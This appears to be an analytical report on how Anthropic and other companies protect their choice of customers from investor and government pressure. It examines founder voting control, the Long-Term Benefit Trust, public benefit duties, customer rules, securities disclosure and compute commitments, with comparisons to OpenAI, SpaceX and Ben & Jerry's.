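A lab can protect its choice of customers by limiting its investors' votes, publishing rules on whom it will serve, disclosing who owns it, and raising money from many sources. Anthropic has done all of these to some degree, and its IPO filings make its arrangements the easiest to examine. Those arrangements give shareholders almost no chance of outvoting the founders, but they protect the company less from an investor that can withhold money or computing power.

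### The founders' controlling share

The Class F share that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold jointly carries 50.1% of general votes no matter how much other stock Anthropic issues. A founder could give away 98% of their own shares and still have a say in how the Class F share votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. This matters because each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

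Public shareholders couldn't force Anthropic to accept every lawful military use of Claude, even if they all voted together. They can't replace the directors either, because the founders have enough votes to decide the elections for any seats that the Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't fill.

The arrangement is weakest when the founders disagree. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A shareholders' votes. Suppose three founders want to accept a government's terms, three want to refuse and one abstains. If Class A holders voted 60% to 40% to accept, the founders' share would split the same way, and the investors' side would win. The founders would still have some influence, since they each own about 240 million Class A shares, probably close to a fifth of the class in total.

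The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then split into three groups serving three-year terms. An investor who wanted new directors could contest only about a third of the seats each year.

Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Under that arrangement, the other shareholders can't correct the founders' mistakes. If the founders decided to sell to an abusive government, the other shareholders could do little except complain or sell their shares.

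Investors in other technology companies don't seem to have suffered financially from such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, shares in newly listed technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years. But the most promising companies can most easily get investors to accept few votes, so the share structure may not have caused the higher returns.

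### What the trust can do, and who can overrule it

The trust fills four of Anthropic's seven board seats through its Class T share, which has no expiry date. The trustees choose their own successors and hold no equity in Anthropic, so investors can't appoint trustees or reward them with a higher share price.

The trust's majority can be thinner than it sounds. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted the directors in early October:

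| Who chose them | Directors in office |
|---|---|
| The trust | Three, with a fourth seat vacant |
| Common shareholders | Dario and Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred investors | Yasmin Razavi, of the venture firm Spark Capital |

With the seat empty, the trust's directors and the others could tie three to three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break the tie. The IPO changed these rules. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trust and the founders can now elect every director between them. Outside investors therefore no longer have a seat of their own.

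The trustees don't approve individual customers. Popular AI notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence a military contract mainly through the directors they appoint. Before the IPO, Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. It is unclear whether installing Claude on a defence ministry's own network would count as a transfer.

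Two of the four current trustees have backgrounds in national security. Richard Fontaine runs a Washington think tank on the subject, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government. They can probably judge a military contract better than most directors. They may also share more of the Pentagon's outlook than a critic of military AI would like.

A supermajority of Anthropic's investors may have been able to terminate the company's trust and remove its directors, according to a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School that Gioino (2026) describes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Fried approved of this "kill switch" because it discourages trustees from going too far. He expects them to back down if investors strongly dislike a plan. If he is right, investors could influence the trust without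 a vote.

Loops found no provision in the September version of the charter that lets shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust's own agreement, which was then secret. Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus later in October, as Rijo reported.

The IPO seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can now do so together. Employees vote on certain matters through a special class of stock, which they lose if they join a competitor. If outside investors can no longer overrule the trust, it is safer from them but depends more on the founders' goodwill.

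### The duties of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

If a shareholder sues a board for turning down a profitable government contract, a law that requires directors to consider interests besides profit helps the board defend its decision. The extra protection is modest, though, because American courts already give the directors of ordinary companies wide freedom in business decisions.

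The duty doesn't specify which governments directors should serve. They could argue that humanity benefits if democracies have the best military AI, or if nobody uses Claude in weapons. Delaware courts will generally accept a decision based on either argument if it isn't plainly unreasonable and the directors are informed and have no personal interest in the outcome.

People harmed by a government's use of Claude can't enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the IPO price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to give directors the accountability and incentives they need to balance those interests.

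A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, which began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, had dropped the designation the year before without announcing it. In Delaware, dropping it normally requires approval from the board and a majority of the votes, though a company's charter can require more.

Axios suggested in June that some investors might value Anthropic's stock less because of the status, particularly if disputes like the one with the Pentagon drew attention to it. Strong demand at the IPO makes a large discount unlikely.

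### OpenAI's foundation and Musk's control of SpaceX

The OpenAI Foundation has broader formal powers than Anthropic's trust. It appoints all of OpenAI's directors, so Microsoft and SoftBank can't vote in a board that would accept or refuse a particular government as a customer. The Foundation's safety committee can also veto decisions related to safety.

OpenAI's board had full legal control when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but it still had to reverse the decision. Nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the board brought Altman back and most of its members left. Microsoft had no vote, but it could offer the staff jobs and computing power, which made their threat believable.

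Fried told Gioino that the current directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so few of them can judge the company from outside. Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general who approved its 2025 restructuring to loosen its terms if the structure hurts its chances of an IPO.

SpaceX relies on Elon Musk's voting control. He held about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes before the IPO, according to a filing with the US communications regulator. Those percentages have changed since then, but he still controls the company, so neither MGX nor the Saudi fund can outvote him on whether its AI division serves the Pentagon.

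By his own account, Musk refused a Ukrainian request in 2022 to activate Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Because he controlled SpaceX, its other shareholders had no practical way to overrule him.

Musk's control of SpaceX did not protect it from its largest government customer. When he fell out with President Trump in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk said SpaceX would begin retiring the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA uses to carry astronauts, but retracted the statement within hours. A company with one decision-maker can be very hard for investors to influence and still be exposed to government pressure, because the government knows exactly whom to pressure.

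### When Ben & Jerry's directors gave up a market

In a rare case, directors with a social mission at Ben & Jerry's refused to serve a market. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objection, that they would not renew the licence of the brand's Israeli partner.

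Several US states responded by selling almost $1 billion of their pension funds' Unilever holdings. These states were acting as investors and as governments with a foreign-policy view. Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth over six months, but an unpopular takeover bid during that period also hurt them. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to the brand.

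Fried and Reiter conclude that such directors can hurt investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended. The comparison to Anthropic is limited because Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's and could transfer the rights itself, while Anthropic has no parent company. But Anthropic's trust could face a similar reaction if it backed a boycott that many governments and shareholders opposed.

### Published rules on customers

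A usage policy that applies to everyone gives managers a reason to turn down an investor's request. If the lab grants an investor an exception for a friendly government, journalists or employees may notice that it has broken its own rule.

A lab's managers can usually change its public rules on how its AI may be used. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Neither company held a shareholder vote on the change. A lab can also sign a government contract whose terms differ from those rules, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

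US securities law has no general rule requiring a lab to tell investors about a new usage policy. The lab would have to tell them if the change were important to the value of the business, for example because it closed off a large market, or if silence would make the lab's earlier statements misleading. An investor could also negotiate a right to advance notice, which might not be public.

Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership is more definite. In September 2025, Anthropic barred customers controlled by owners in China or other unsupported regions, including any company more than 50% owned by companies based there. The rule covers both direct and indirect ownership, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic was concerned that such owners could be required to share data or cooperate with their governments' intelligence services.

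Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a customer:

**60% × 60% = 36%**

The Chinese company has an economic share below half, but it controls the holding company, which controls the customer. Anthropic could refuse the sale because its rule covers control as well as ownership.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A $200 million loss would have been about 4% of the company's annualized revenue at the time, just over $5 billion. Anthropic was willing to give up more than a token amount of revenue for a policy on foreign governments.

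The rule covers customers, not shareholders, so it doesn't stop a Chinese company from buying Anthropic's listed stock. It also doesn't apply to businesses owned by Abu Dhabi or Qatar. Managers could extend it to other countries, or repeal it, without asking the shareholders.

### What a listed company has to disclose

Disclosure can expose an investor's pressure on a lab, or the reasons for it, but doesn't stop the investor from applying it. Listed US companies publish accounts every quarter and must also report certain events, including important contracts outside their ordinary business, within four business days.

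Most government sales would escape these rules. A lab that already serves governments can treat another such contract as ordinary business. Accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, and they count the whole US federal government as a single customer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that pace for a year, the threshold would be about $6.8 billion:

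**$17.0bn × 4 × 10% = $6.8bn**

Anthropic could sign contracts with dozens of foreign ministries, each the size of its Pentagon agreement, without naming any of them in its accounts. Securities rules also let companies leave out classified information.

The rules on large shareholders are more useful. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed class of voting stock must disclose it. An investor who wants to influence control of the company must describe its plans in a Schedule 13D. A passive investor can file the shorter Schedule 13G.

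In February 2025, officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission explained when pressuring managers can disqualify an investor from using the shorter disclosure form. One example was a shareholder threatening to vote against directors unless the company takes a specific step on a political policy. A threat over military customers could qualify. BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the largest asset managers, briefly paused their meetings with companies while they studied the guidance.

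But the 5% rule excludes non-voting stock. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company, yet it could urge Dario Amodei every week to settle with the Pentagon without having to file either form. The guidance also focuses on threats to use votes, while Amazon's influence comes from money and data centres.

MGX probably also holds less than 5% of Anthropic's voting shares, the level above which the prospectus had to list holders. By a rough count of those shares, a 5% stake would be worth $35–40 billion at the IPO price. Quarterly filings may eventually reveal the fund's stake. Investment managers with more than $100 million in US-listed shares generally have to report their holdings each quarter, and the first reports to cover Anthropic are due in mid-February 2027. Mubadala, one of MGX's founders, already files these reports, but it isn't certain that MGX will have to.

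### Cash, several suppliers and $895 billion of commitments

Having many investors and plenty of cash reduces any one investor's leverage. Anthropic's cash before its IPO and the money it raised in November total roughly $250 billion. But Rijo reported that the company's amended filing listed about $895.4 billion in commitments, about 3.6 times that total, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

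Anthropic will pay most of this from future sales, so the schedule matters a great deal. The commitments run for up to about two decades, but the largest known cloud contracts end sooner. The table compares even payments over different periods with the third quarter's revenue at an annual rate, about $68 billion:

| If Anthropic paid evenly over | Cost per year | Share of current annual revenue |
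|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $45bn | 66% |
| 10 years | $90bn | 132% |
| 7 years | $128bn | 189% |

These are illustrations, since the real payments won't be even. On the 20-year schedule, Anthropic might never need to please a particular fund. On either shorter schedule, it would need much higher revenue or a lot of new capital, and investors would regain some influence if growth fell short of expectations.

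Anthropic has also spread its computing among several suppliers. The minimum it must spend with Google and Amazon combined is about 26% of its commitments. Claude can run on Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, so a dispute with one supplier would not shut the company down. Such a dispute could still be very disruptive, because the other suppliers are unlikely to have enough spare capacity to replace the lost computing.

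Buying computing short-term keeps a lab from being tied to suppliers that may also be its shareholders, but it costs more than signing long contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, at significantly higher prices than it pays under multiyear contracts. This helped turn the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. If we assume, for illustration, that the short-term capacity cost 25% more, Anthropic paid an extra $1 billion that quarter.

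### Do these structures guard against the wrong threat?

An anonymous essay, *the trust*, argues that Anthropic built its structure to withstand shareholders, while governments apply pressure through contract terms, regulation and designations. The essay is a weak source, but events support its main point. Anthropic's trust and the founders' votes could not stop the Pentagon from designating the company a supply-chain risk, or the Commerce Department from issuing its export order in June. Amazon reportedly prompted that order without using any shareholder rights.

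One reply is that a government often needs shareholders to make its pressure work. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's business in February, investors could call Amodei but could not remove him. At an ordinary company, if a government frightened enough shareholders, they might replace the chief executive with one who would accept the government's terms. The founders' Class F share, created since then, makes that outcome even less likely at Anthropic.

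Defenders can also say that no company charter should be able to overrule a government. Courts and legislatures exist to limit what officials do, and Anthropic won in one court. This is a fair legal argument, but it doesn't help a lab whose customers leave before a judge rules.

The reply about suppliers is weaker. A long contract probably gives Anthropic a legal claim to its computing capacity, so a cloud company that cut it off for serving a particular customer would risk a lawsuit. The company would risk less by offering worse terms on the next contract or giving a competitor its newest chips first. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by using more suppliers, but not by giving its founders more votes.

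Founders with voting control can refuse the Pentagon, but they can also drop every restriction on military use at any time. Holding a lab to a particular policy on governments therefore requires something that binds its managers too, such as a law or a charter provision that the founders can't amend alone.

### Which safeguard helps with which conflict

| Safeguard | Investors want the lab to accept a government's terms | Investors want the lab to avoid a government | A government distrusts the investors | The government is an investor |
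|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' voting control | Blocks votes, but not withheld money or supplies | Blocks votes, but not withheld money or supplies | Helps show that foreign owners can't choose directors | Works against ordinary shares, but not a golden share |
| Trust or foundation that elects directors | Protects the board, if staff and funders don't revolt | Protects the board, if staff and funders don't revolt | Helps, if the government trusts the trustees | Works unless the government gets a say in appointments |
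| Public benefit duty | Makes a refusal easier to defend in court | Makes a sale easier to defend in court | Little effect | Little effect |
| Published customer rules | Give managers a reason to refuse, until they change the rules | Help if the rules treat similar governments alike | Little effect, because they cover customers | Weak if the government can demand exceptions |
| Disclosure | Can expose pressure from large voting shareholders | Can expose pressure from large voting shareholders | Helps, but misses many non-voting stakes | Can reveal the terms of the stake |
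| Cash and many funders | Strong while the money lasts | Strong while the money lasts | Reduces dependence on any one owner | Makes it easier to decline public money |
| Several computing suppliers | Limits one supplier's leverage | Limits one supplier's leverage | Helps if one supplier's owners are the worry | Little effect on the government's legal powers |
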